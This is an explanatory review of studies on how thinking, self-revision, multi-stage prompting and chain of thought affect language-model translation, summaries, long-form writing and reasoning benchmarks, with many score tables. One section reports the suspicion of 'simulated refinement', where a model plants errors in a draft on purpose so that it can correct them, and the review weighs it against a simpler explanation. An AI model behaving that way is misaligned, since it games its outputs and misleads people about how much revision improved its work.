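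Whether thinking first appears to improve translation can depend on the metric. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) tested 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks, including literary, biomedical and deliberately ambiguous texts. They scored the translations with COMET and with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a judge. When Qwen3-32B could think for up to 1,000 tokens, the judge's score rose from 90.9 to 91.6 out of 100, but COMET fell from 80.4 to 80.2. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The researchers had no human ratings to check which score was more accurate.

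### Longer thinking

Li, Ji and Tiedemann limited the number of thinking tokens, with software closing the thinking block when a model reached the limit. For general-purpose models, most scores barely changed once the limit was above about 100 tokens. Qwen3-32B scored 91.5 on the judge's scale and 79.9 on COMET with both a 1,000-token and a 2,000-token limit.

The researchers also tried to make models think past their natural stopping point. When a model was about to close its thinking block, the software inserted the word "wait" once, and the model continued. This added roughly 100 to 300 tokens and lowered 55 of 64 scores. The size of the drop again depended on the metric. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B lost about two points on COMET, while the judge's score hardly changed.

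Longer thinking helped three models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to reason about metaphors and similes. On texts containing these, the 14-billion-parameter version's score rose from 76.9 with a 100-token limit to 82.2 with 500 tokens, then levelled off as the model stopped using the extra tokens. Other literary texts showed no consistent gain. The experiment didn't test these models without thinking, so the gain on metaphors and similes may partly reflect how poorly a 100-token limit suits a model trained to write several hundred.

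### Revising a draft with thinking

Li, Ji and Tiedemann then had each Qwen3 model revise a draft it had written without thinking. They concluded that extra thinking is highly effective for revision but has limited value for direct translation. In their figures, however, the two gains appear to be about the same size. The table shows the change in the judge's score relative to a direct translation without thinking. Where the model thinks, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

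| Qwen3 model | Thinks, then translates | Revises without thinking | Revises with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.79 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| 1.7B | +1.26 | −1.41 | +0.60 |
| 4B | +1.47 | −0.07 | +1.19 |
| 8B | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.49 |
| 14B | +0.35 | +0.04 | +0.33 |
| 32B | +0.61 | +0.22 | +0.30 |

Most of these models clearly revise better when they think. Without thinking, a second pass did little, and it made the 1.7-billion-parameter model's translations worse. But four of the six models gained at least as much by thinking and translating from scratch. This is another form of the re-solving problem. The second pass had a thinking budget that the first pass lacked, so it might have done just as well without the draft. The comparison is only approximate, because the researchers seem to have averaged the benchmarks differently in the two experiments. The two approaches also score roughly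 the same on the judge's other metric, which ignores the human reference.

A second version of the revision prompt included a score for the draft out of 100. The score came partly from comparing the draft with a human reference, so this version was not strict self-refinement. Even with that outside help, the score barely improved the translations. Without thinking, it made no consistent difference. With 1,000 tokens of thinking, it changed the results by no more than 0.2 points for every model except the 1.7-billion-parameter one, which did 0.35 points better with the score.

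Marmonier and colleagues asked models with thinking turned on to write two to five successive translations in one output, assessing each before writing the next. Gemma 4 31B's MetricX-24 score improved from 3.50 on its first translation to 3.35 on its second. When the same model thought and then wrote only one translation, it scored 3.32. The smaller Gemma model followed the same pattern, and neither Qwen3 model's score changed by more than 0.07 points between its first and second versions. For the Gemma models, revision only made up for a weaker first attempt. The scores for third and later versions are not comparable because the models chose how many to write, so the averages cover different segments.

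In *ReflectMT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more favourable evidence for revision. They prompted reasoning models to translate from English into Chinese, either directly or by drafting, critiquing and refining in a single output. On WMT24 texts, revision raised the scores given by a GPT-4o judge from 84.0 to 85.6 for DeepSeek-R1, from 82.6 to 85.9 for Qwen3-8B, and from 78.9 to 84.5 for QwQ-32B. Scores on MetricX-24, a trained metric, improved by only 0.05 to 0.08 points. Thinking also produced a bigger improvement with a language model judge than with a trained metric. Revision used more tokens than direct translation, 1,069 per sentence instead of 605 for DeepSeek-R1.

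Editing someone else's work is a different task, and here thinking had opposite effects on two model families. Marmonier and colleagues gave models a professional human translation to improve. These are the MetricX-24 scores after editing, compared with 3.02 for the unedited human drafts:

| Model | Edits without thinking | Edits with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.28 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 3.38 |
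| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.90 | 2.76 |

Thinking helped both Gemma models revise drafts but made both Qwen3 models worse at it, although it had improved direct translation for all four. The differences between modes are small but statistically significant. Both families edited the same drafts in the same languages, so the split must come from the models, not from the language or metric. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's reasoning leads it to over-correct good drafts. All the models in the study rewrote between 87% and 99% of the drafts, while human editors left about half unchanged.

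The scoring probably exaggerates the damage, because the reference was the human-edited version of the same draft. Where the editor had changed nothing, the draft and the reference were identical, so any rewriting moved the text away from the reference, even if the new wording was equally good. This makes Gemma 4 31B's improvement on the human drafts more impressive.

### Training on traces that revise

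If ordinary traces fail because they contain no revisions, training a model on traces that do might fix the problem. To test this, Rajaee and colleagues had a specialised model, Command A Translate, draft a translation of each document, revise it for meaning, revise it for fluency and produce a final version. Fewer than 10% of the 320,000 translations improved substantially through these steps, and the researchers kept about 28,000 that did. Each training trace contained the full draft, followed by revisions of only the sentences that had clearly benefited. They then fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on the traces and the final translations.

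| Training data for Command A Reasoning | XCOMET |
|---|---|
| None, thinking on | 77.3 |
| None, thinking off | 78.3 |
| Final translations only | 81.5 |
| Final translations with ordinary traces | 81.6 |
| Final translations with revising traces | 82.0 |

The full method gained 4.7 points over the original model with thinking on. Training on good translations with no reasoning accounted for 4.2 of those points, and the revising traces added the other 0.5, which Rajaee and colleagues consider a difference that people would notice. The gain from the traces was 1.1 points in Arabic and no more than 0.2 in Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

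The traces seemed to matter more when the final translations were weaker. With Command A Reasoning's own translations as the targets, the model scored 79.1 after training on revising traces and 78.1 after training on ordinary ones. However, the revising traces contained drafts and revisions by the stronger Command A Translate, so the model was learning from better translations as well as from an example of how to revise.

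Zebaze and colleagues compared two kinds of reasoning trace by training a small Gemma 3 model to translate from English into Xhosa on output from a larger teacher model. Training on traces that explained how to reach the translation, in six different styles, worked slightly worse than training on plain pairs of source and translation. Training on traces from multi-stage prompting methods worked better, by up to 3.5 BLEU points and 2 MetricX points. Most of those methods, including the four-stage prompt and Self-Refine, produce one or more complete translations along the way.

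To test whether the attempts themselves were responsible, the researchers trained the model without the traces. They used a quality metric to pick the best translation from the original target and the attempts in each trace, then trained the model on that translation. For all four methods that produce full drafts, this beat training on the traces. Choosing the best attempt across all the methods improved MetricX from about 8 to 5.6 with the same number of training pairs. Adding more translated sentences also worked well. The one method whose traces remained useful splits a sentence into short phrases and translates each, which suggests that partial translations can help as intermediate steps.

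In *ReflectMT*, revision raised the score only when a critique came between the draft and the revision. A model fine-tuned to write a draft and then a revision, with no critique, scored 76.9 on the draft and 76.5 on the revision. With a critique, the score rose from 76.4 to 77.3. These are again GPT-4o's ratings of English-to-Chinese translations.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Translation has no equivalent of the automatic checkers available for mathematics and code, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to score the outputs. They first rewarded good drafts and revisions, then shifted the reward towards the draft. By the end, the model had learned to produce in one attempt what had previously taken two. Its drafts scored 86.16 on WMT24 and its revisions 86.19, and it changed fewer than 1% of its drafts.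 In a blind test on 150 sentences, two bilingual researchers rated these single-pass translations at 91.3 out of 100, compared with 90.0 for DeepSeek-R1 with a critique and revision. The sample is small, but this is the only human rating of translation quality that compares systems in any of these experiments.

### Correcting mistakes in the reasoning

Translation traces often contain mistakes. In an example from *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, by Bao and Carpuat (2026), Qwen3-8B had to translate a chick's "down" into Spanish. It used a word for a pen nib in both its trace and its final translation. Bao and Carpuat had GPT-5.2 look for such mistakes in traces by two small models, on 100 sentences in each of seven languages. It flagged at least one in 73% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 80% of Ministral-3-8B's. Bilingual annotators checked a sample of the Qwen3-8B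 flags and confirmed 93% of them in Urdu but only 50% in Spanish.

Next, the researchers deleted each faulty step, or added a warning that it might be wrong, and had the model translate again with the edited trace in its prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this fixed fewer than 7% of the flagged errors and changed COMET by at most about 0.1 points out of 100. The same edits fixed between 20% and 61% of Ministral-3-8B's errors in six of the seven languages, but COMET still moved by less than one point in most cases. The models read the edited traces as ordinary text with thinking off, so they may have relied on them less than on their own live reasoning.

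Replacing the whole trace could have a much larger effect. Bao and Carpuat let the model see a human reference translation while it wrote a new trace, then had it translate using only that trace. COMET scores for Urdu rose by 10.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 8.9 for Ministral-3-8B, but the changes in other languages were much smaller. A trace written that way can include much of the correct translation, so the Urdu result, like the training experiments, suggests that these models benefit most from reasoning that already contains a good translation.

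## How do the two compare on summaries and open-ended answers?

Revision usually raises the scores that model judges give to summaries and other open-ended text, especially when the model has specific qualities to check for. On hard questions with strict marking, simply asking the model to improve its answer helps very little. There is less evidence that decomposition helps. Extra stages help when researchers tailor them to a task using questions with known answers, but generic outlines have not clearly improved finished texts.

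### Self-Refine's seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues tested their loop of answer, critique and revision on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The prompts included worked examples of good critiques and revisions. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Score | Direct answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Reply in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
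| Invent an acronym for a title | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Make code more readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Make code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solve grade-school maths problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference scores make some gains look larger than they are. In the conversation task, the two scores add up to 100 for every model, so each score appears to be that method's share of wins against the other. Two equally good methods would score 50 each. GPT-4's 49-point "gain" therefore means the revised reply won about three times in four. The average gain of about 20 points across all tasks mixes margins like this with ordinary percentages.

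The researchers also compared 150 pairs of outputs for each preference task themselves, without knowing which method had produced which. For sentiment, they preferred the revised version in 75% of cases and the direct version in 21%. The figures were 48% and 20% for conversation, and 45% and 12% for acronyms. The rest were ties.

Self-Refine hardly changed the maths scores. ChatGPT's critique found nothing wrong in 94% of cases. When an outside check limited revision to wrong answers, GPT-3.5's score rose by 4.8 points. Scores on the concept task may have improved so much because a missing word in a sentence is much easier to notice than a subtle error in a calculation.

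Madaan and colleagues tested whether the critique mattered by removing it or replacing it with generic advice, such as a request to make the code more efficient.

| Task and model | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code, ChatGPT | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |

ChatGPT's direct answers made 23.9% of programs faster. Revision without feedback raised that share by only 0.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the full method. For acronyms, generic feedback worked nearly as well as specific feedback, but the sentiment task failed completely without any feedback. One of the paper's examples of feedback for that task is simply to increase the negative sentiment, so the feedback may have helped partly by restating the goal.

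The critique could also give the model the judge's criteria. For acronyms, the critique scored pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title and positive associations, and the prompt for the GPT-4 judge listed the same four criteria. Putting them in the first prompt might therefore achieve some of the gain in one call.

Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gains from self-refinement. Madaan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's revised output with four unrevised ones, and human judges preferred the revised output to all four. This test is demanding, but it doesn't equalize the number of model calls, since four rounds of critique and revision can take nine.

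### One prompt or three for a revised summary

Self-Refine makes a separate call for each step, but a single prompt can also cover the draft, critique and revision. Sun, Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024), using InstruSum, a set of 100 BBC news articles, each with a requirement for the summary, such as including particular information or using a bulleted list.

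A GPT-4 judge compared every summary with the one GPT-4 wrote directly. The summaries in each pair were unlabeled and in random order. The table shows wins, ties and losses out of 100.

| Model | One prompt, draft | One prompt, revised | Three prompts, draft | Three prompts, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34–40–26 | 53–29–18 | the baseline | 77–14–9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10–14–76 | 12–13–75 | 12–22–66 | 21–17–62 |
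| Mixtral 8×7B | 12–29–59 | 19–25–56 | 18–27–55 | 27–21–52 |

All three models did best with three prompts. Two postgraduate students compared the revised summaries for 30 of the articles and mostly agreed with each other. They preferred the three-prompt version by 14 to 8 for GPT-4, 16 to 9 for GPT-3.5 and 11 to 3 for Mixtral, with the rest tied. The samples are too small to rule out chance for any one model.

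Length may have influenced the GPT-4 judge. Summaries that GPT-4 revised with three prompts were 54% longer than its direct ones, and those it revised with one prompt were 29% longer. The judge rated the three-prompt summaries as leaving out less of the important information but including more irrelevant material. On relevance alone, they lost 42 comparisons and won 19.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described a bias in model judges towards long answers, which it tested by padding answers with repetitive lists. Newer judges seem less vulnerable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges favoured padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Sun and colleagues used older versions of GPT-4 and didn't control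 for length, so the 77 wins probably overstate the improvement.

### Do models write weak drafts when they expect to revise?

A single prompt gives the model the instructions to critique and revise before it writes its draft. Sun and colleagues suspect that this can produce "simulated refinement", in which the model puts errors in the draft on purpose and then corrects them.

The summaries by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral fit this idea. Their one-prompt drafts were worse than their ordinary drafts, and revision raised them only to about the level of the ordinary drafts. Mixtral's revised one-prompt summaries won 19 comparisons and lost 56, while its ordinary drafts won 18 and lost 55.

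GPT-3.5's critiques are also consistent with the model making deliberate errors in the one-prompt method, since such errors would be easy to point out. Sun and colleagues scored the critiques for accuracy and completeness, using GPT-4's critiques as a reference. The one-prompt critiques scored 52.5 on the combined measure and the three-prompt critiques 24.8, even though the one-prompt method produced worse summaries.

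But GPT-4's one-prompt drafts won 34 comparisons against its direct summaries and lost 26, so there is no sign that it writes weaker drafts when the prompt also asks for a revision. A simpler explanation for the other two models is that a long, complicated prompt leads to a worse draft, with more problems to critique. A test could separate these explanations by telling the model that it will revise later, then collecting only the draft.

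Marmonier and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Gemma models' translations. Whatever the cause, comparing a draft with its revision in the same output can exaggerate the benefit of revising, so the direct answer is a better baseline.

### Revising hard answers with and without feedback

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult questions from 11 fields, including law essays, humanities essays and mathematics. Each question has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. Models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then corrected them. Others came from the institutions that set the questions. GPT-4.1 marks each item, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them.

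After its first answer, a model could revise up to four times. The basic prompt called for another revision if the model found room for improvement, and a stop word otherwise. A second version added the full checklist but did not mark which items the answer had failed. In a third, the model received only the failed items, reworded as instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

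| Model | First answer | Bare request | Full checklist | Failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | – | 95.5 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points from bare requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full checklist added 44.5 points over a bare request, and identifying the failed items added another 18.9.

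These figures are better evidence for the value of knowing the requirements than for the value of critique. Checklist items can name a particular fact or an intermediate conclusion, which gives the model part of the answer. The model also received the checklist only after its first answer, so a fresh attempt with the same checklist might have done just as well. This is the re-solving problem again.

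Most models used the stop word around the third or fourth turn, although few of their answers met every requirement. Forcing them to continue might not help much, because models that kept going longer tended to score lower. The main difficulty seems to be finding the faults. When Lee and colleagues gave models half of the checklist items as feedback, the models addressed those but still struggled with the rest. Madaan and colleagues had found something similar in 35 failed revisions of code and maths, where bad feedback caused 94% of the failures and poor use of good feedback caused 6%.

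DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned less when revising. Its second-turn reasoning was 70% shorter than its first and had far fewer of the phrases that usually signal checking or correction. In one example, it used the third turn to confirm that its earlier answer was consistent rather than try another approach.

The overall average is a poor guide to open-ended writing because nearly half the questions are in mathematics or statistics. In law, bare requests raised the pass rate by 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though GPT-5 did poorly there. Small changes are also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on only 90% of the checklist judgements they reviewed, and one wrong judgement on a ten-item checklist can change whether an answer passes.

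The test also leaves out Self-Refine's middle step, since it didn't require the models to write a critique before revising. It therefore shows the limits of asking a model again on hard questions, but the full method may not have the same limits.

### Feedback from the judge that gives the score

Simply requesting a better draft achieved more in *Vibe Patenting*, a study of patent drafting by Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026). GPT-5.6 drafted patent applications for nine inventions and revised them over four rounds. In one condition, it received only a request to improve the draft. In the other, it also received a detailed report from a separate model judge, which scored the drafts from 1 to 10.

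| Reasoning setting | First draft | Bare request | Judge's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

The bare request produced 70% of the total gain with Instant and 51% with Extra-High. Instant drafts revised without feedback also slightly outscored the first drafts written with Extra-High reasoning. The results may look better here than on the law and maths questions partly because a 10-point scale can register partial improvements that an all-or-nothing checklist misses.

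The same judge wrote the feedback and gave the scores, so the extra gain may only show that GPT-5.6 learned to score well with that judge. A patent attorney also scored 22 of the drafts. The attorney's scores matched the judge's fairly well on the figures (a correlation of 0.83), but hardly at all on the strength of the claims (0.10) or how well the application would survive examination (0.04).

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) addressed this problem by using judges from a different model family to score the final versions. After six rounds, revision with a judge's feedback was only 0.06 standard deviations better than generic revision, with an uncertainty interval from −0.17 to 0.30. This is no clear evidence that a judge's feedback helps, but a modest benefit is still possible because the experiment was small, with 40 items in the feedback group and 20 in the control group.

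### Learning which stages to use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the stages by hand. In *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) had software search for the number of stages and the instructions for each. Their method comes closer to testing whether a specific structure adds anything to plain refinement.

The search starts with one simple prompt. At each step, the software rewrites a prompt, adds a stage or splits one prompt into two consecutive stages. Each later stage receives the original question and the previous stage's output. In one example, a split produced a stage that analysed the constraints and another that wrote the response. The model proposes rewrites and new stages based on three training questions, its own reasoning on them and the correct answers. The software tests promising changes on a separate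 set of questions and returns the version with the best average score.

Zhou and Cheng compared the resulting pipelines with a fixed version of Self-Refine on five benchmarks. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B: direct | Self-Refine | Learned stages | GPT-4.1-mini: direct | Self-Refine | Learned stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 56.0 |
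| LiveBench Math | 57.4 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 37.3 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| BBEH (varied reasoning) | 23.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 27.0 | 34.3 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 40.7 | 39.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 51.7 |
| **Average** | 42.6 | 46.5 | 51.2 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 49.0 |
| **Calls per question** | 1 | up to 7 | 2 | 1 | up to 7 | 3 |

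The learned pipelines beat Self-Refine by 4.8 and 4.4 points on average and used fewer calls. On IFBench, the benchmark closest to open-ended writing, the two methods tied for both models.

However, unlike Self-Refine, the learned pipelines had training questions with correct answers. GEPA, an earlier method, is a better control because it also learns from such questions but only rewrites prompts, without adding stages. Across the five benchmarks, GEPA averaged 45.4 with Qwen3.5-9B and 44.9 with GPT-4.1-mini, and learned stages scored 5.9 and 4.1 points higher. On HotpotQA, GEPA scored 51.0 with both models, so better instructions could explain almost all of the improvement there.

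Zhou and Cheng also ran their search without the option to split prompts, and the averages fell to 48.6 for Qwen3.5-9B and 45.3 for GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini, the pipelines that allowed splitting averaged 3.0 calls instead of 2.2, which could account for some of the difference. With Qwen3.5-9B they averaged 2.0 calls instead of 2.2, so extra calls can't explain the gain from splitting.

This is fairly good evidence that dividing the work suitably can improve on generic refinement. But the researchers didn't match token counts, and they used at most 300 test questions per benchmark, so a three-point lead is nine questions or fewer.

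### Outlining first or revising afterwards

Planning ought to matter more in long texts, where a poor structure is hard to repair later. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared giving a model all of a story's requirements at the start with adding them turn by turn. It suggests that a model may patch the existing story when requirements arrive late instead of planning it again, though the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

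Few good studies directly compare outlining with revising. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, compared four outline-based systems with direct writing, chain of thought and two rounds of self-refinement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and judged all the texts. The outline scores are out of 5. The two writing scores are out of 10, and each uses a different set of criteria.

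| Method | Outline | Writing (HANNA) | Writing (WriteJudge) | Characters per single chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.70 | 2,419 |
| Chain of thought | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.17 | 2,833 |
| Self-refinement | 3.03 | 5.50 | 6.06 | 3,262 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 6.00 | 3,346 |
| Dome | 3.59 | 5.57 | 6.08 | 3,665 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 6.19 | 4,142 |
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6,596 |

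All four outline-based systems produced better outlines than the other methods, but three of them scored below direct writing on both measures of the finished text. The fourth, SuperWriter, scored higher than direct writing on one measure and slightly lower on the other, and its chapters were much longer. Self-refinement did no better than direct writing.

None of these differences in writing quality is reliable. The scores come from only six source texts and vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.0 points. Song also gave each method an existing text to work from instead of a writing brief, and left out parts of some systems, including SuperWriter's refinement stage.

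*Plan-and-Write* (2025) examined the narrower question of whether planning helps a model write to a requested length. Planning helped with summaries, but for stories, five of six models came closer to the target length with a plain prompt. The paper suggests that planning is more useful for condensing existing material than for inventing new material.

Planning and revision can also work together. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) tested parts of a system that writes surveys of research papers. An outline that the system updated as it read more papers scored 0.46 points higher for coverage and 0.33 higher for structure than one built in a single pass. Removing the final review and revision stage also lowered quality. The test covered only five topics, and because it compared two kinds of outline, it doesn't show how well the system would do without one.

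Most of the benefit of revising stories seems to come early. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) had one model write a story and another critique it over several rounds. The first revision improved the story much more than later ones did. But the critic's prompt included the original story and identified the new one as a revision, which could have affected the scores.

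The direction of that bias is hard to predict. In an example from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a refined answer scored 8 when the judge also saw the original and 7 when it did not. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), labelling an answer as refined lowered the judge's score by 0.57 points, while human raters saw no difference in quality. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight judges rated the same texts lower when shown low scores from a supposed earlier attempt. A fairer test of revision would hide labels, earlier scores and drafts from the judge.

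## Which tasks benefit from written steps?

Written steps help most with mathematics and formal logic, where a model needs intermediate results to reach the answer. They help little with most questions about everyday knowledge or a passage of text, and they lower accuracy on a few kinds of task. Many newer models write steps unprompted, so telling them to think step by step changes less than it used to. Turning off their thinking still reduces their accuracy on logical questions.

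### Gains by type of task

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences for comparisons between chain of thought and a direct answer. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. The gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. On all other tasks, scores averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

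The researchers don't count that last difference as a success for chain of thought, because it uses more computation than a direct answer. They also left out methods that need several model calls, so their survey can't show whether revision would have helped as much.

They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They prompted each model to answer immediately and, separately, to think step by step. None was a reasoning model and all are now out of date, so the gaps between the columns matter more than the scores.

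| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions that take more than a simple inference but have no agreed formal method, such as murder mysteries. The average gain was small, but results varied widely between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 8.1 points, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5.0. Some of GPT-4o's gain probably came from formatting. On reading questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the scoring software couldn't find an answer in 9.7% of GPT-4o's direct responses, but found one in every response with steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no such failures, so its gain is more convincing.

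Some tasks benefit from written steps only when the model knows which steps to take. On puzzles about allocating people to teams, Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.8 when it answered directly and 65.2 when it was only told to think step by step. With a worked example in the prompt, it scored 63.6 directly and 89.2 with steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved similarly. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the example made the difficult last step clearer.

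Planning helped much less with open-ended answers. Asking models to plan a response before writing it only slightly raised the share of responses that a model judge rated at least 4 out of 5. This fits the weak results for outlines in long-form writing.

### The equals sign on MMLU

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Sprague and colleagues looked for an equals sign in each question and in the model's response, as a rough indicator that the question involved mathematics. They reported that questions with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought.

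That figure is at the upper end of a wide range. The share was 10% for Llama 2 7B, 58% for GPT-4o and 100% for Qwen 2 7B. About 57% of the combined gain of all 14 models came from questions with an equals sign, which made up roughly a tenth of the test. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with many more calculations, the equivalent share was 89%. This is strong evidence that steps help most with equations, but on the original MMLU they also helped somewhat with other questions.

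The equals sign is also less useful for predicting when steps will help, because a question can count as mathematical if the model writes an equation while answering it, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why steps help. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Courtney reports 48 people and Kelly replies that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

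The model wrote its plan as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. It then either gave the answer immediately or worked through the plan in writing. In a third version, a Python interpreter executed the plan for mathematics problems, and an automated theorem prover executed it for logic problems. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on two sets of word problems and two sets of logic questions. GSM8K-Hard has the same kind of problems as GSM8K, but with larger numbers.

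| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deduction) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then software | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |

On the word problems, a plan added only five to seven points. Most of the gain came from writing out the calculation. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly helps with execution, and that models should use software for this work when they can.

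The logic results support the first conclusion less well. On ContextHub, the plan alone produced 11.9 of the 14.9 points that GPT-4o mini gained from ordinary chain of thought. It produced about two thirds of the gain for Llama 3.1 8B but only a fifth for Llama 3.1 70B.

Software had a clear advantage when the numbers were large or the deductions were strict. It had no advantage on ordinary GSM8K problems, where GPT-4o mini could already do the arithmetic in writing. On FOLIO, a quarter of the model's plans contained formulas that the software couldn't run, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses.

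### Asking for steps that the model already writes

In June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether "Think step by step" was still worth adding to a prompt, in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt, which let them measure consistency as well as average accuracy.

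Asking for written steps generally raised average scores among the five models without built-in reasoning, compared with asking for a direct answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7%. GPT-4o mini's gain of 4.4% was not statistically significant. Responses with written steps took 35% to 600% longer, which added about 5 to 15 seconds.

Consistency, measured by the number of questions a model answered correctly all 25 times, often got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o didn't change significantly, but the other three models declined, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling by 17.2%. A model can improve on hard questions and still score lower on this measure, because occasional mistakes on easy questions reduce the score sharply. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 99% to 97%, the chance of 25 correct answers in a row falls from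 78% to 47%. A majority vote would hide most of these mistakes, but someone who makes a single call would still see them.

The three reasoning models gained little or nothing. The average rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly all 25 times also fell, by 13.1%. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds.

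These results show that asking for a chain of thought has lost much of its value, but the steps themselves may still matter. The reasoning models wrote a chain of thought in both conditions, and many ordinary models also write one without being asked. When Meincke and colleagues removed both the instruction to answer directly and the required answer format, most models wrote a short chain of thought anyway, and asking for one had little further effect. Measuring the value of the steps would require comparing answers written with and without them.

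### Turning thinking off in newer models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with thinking on and off. On 1,037 practice questions, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Claude's entire gain came from logical reasoning, where it scored 3.9 points higher, while its reading comprehension score changed by only 0.2 points. Both models scored high without thinking, which left little room for improvement.

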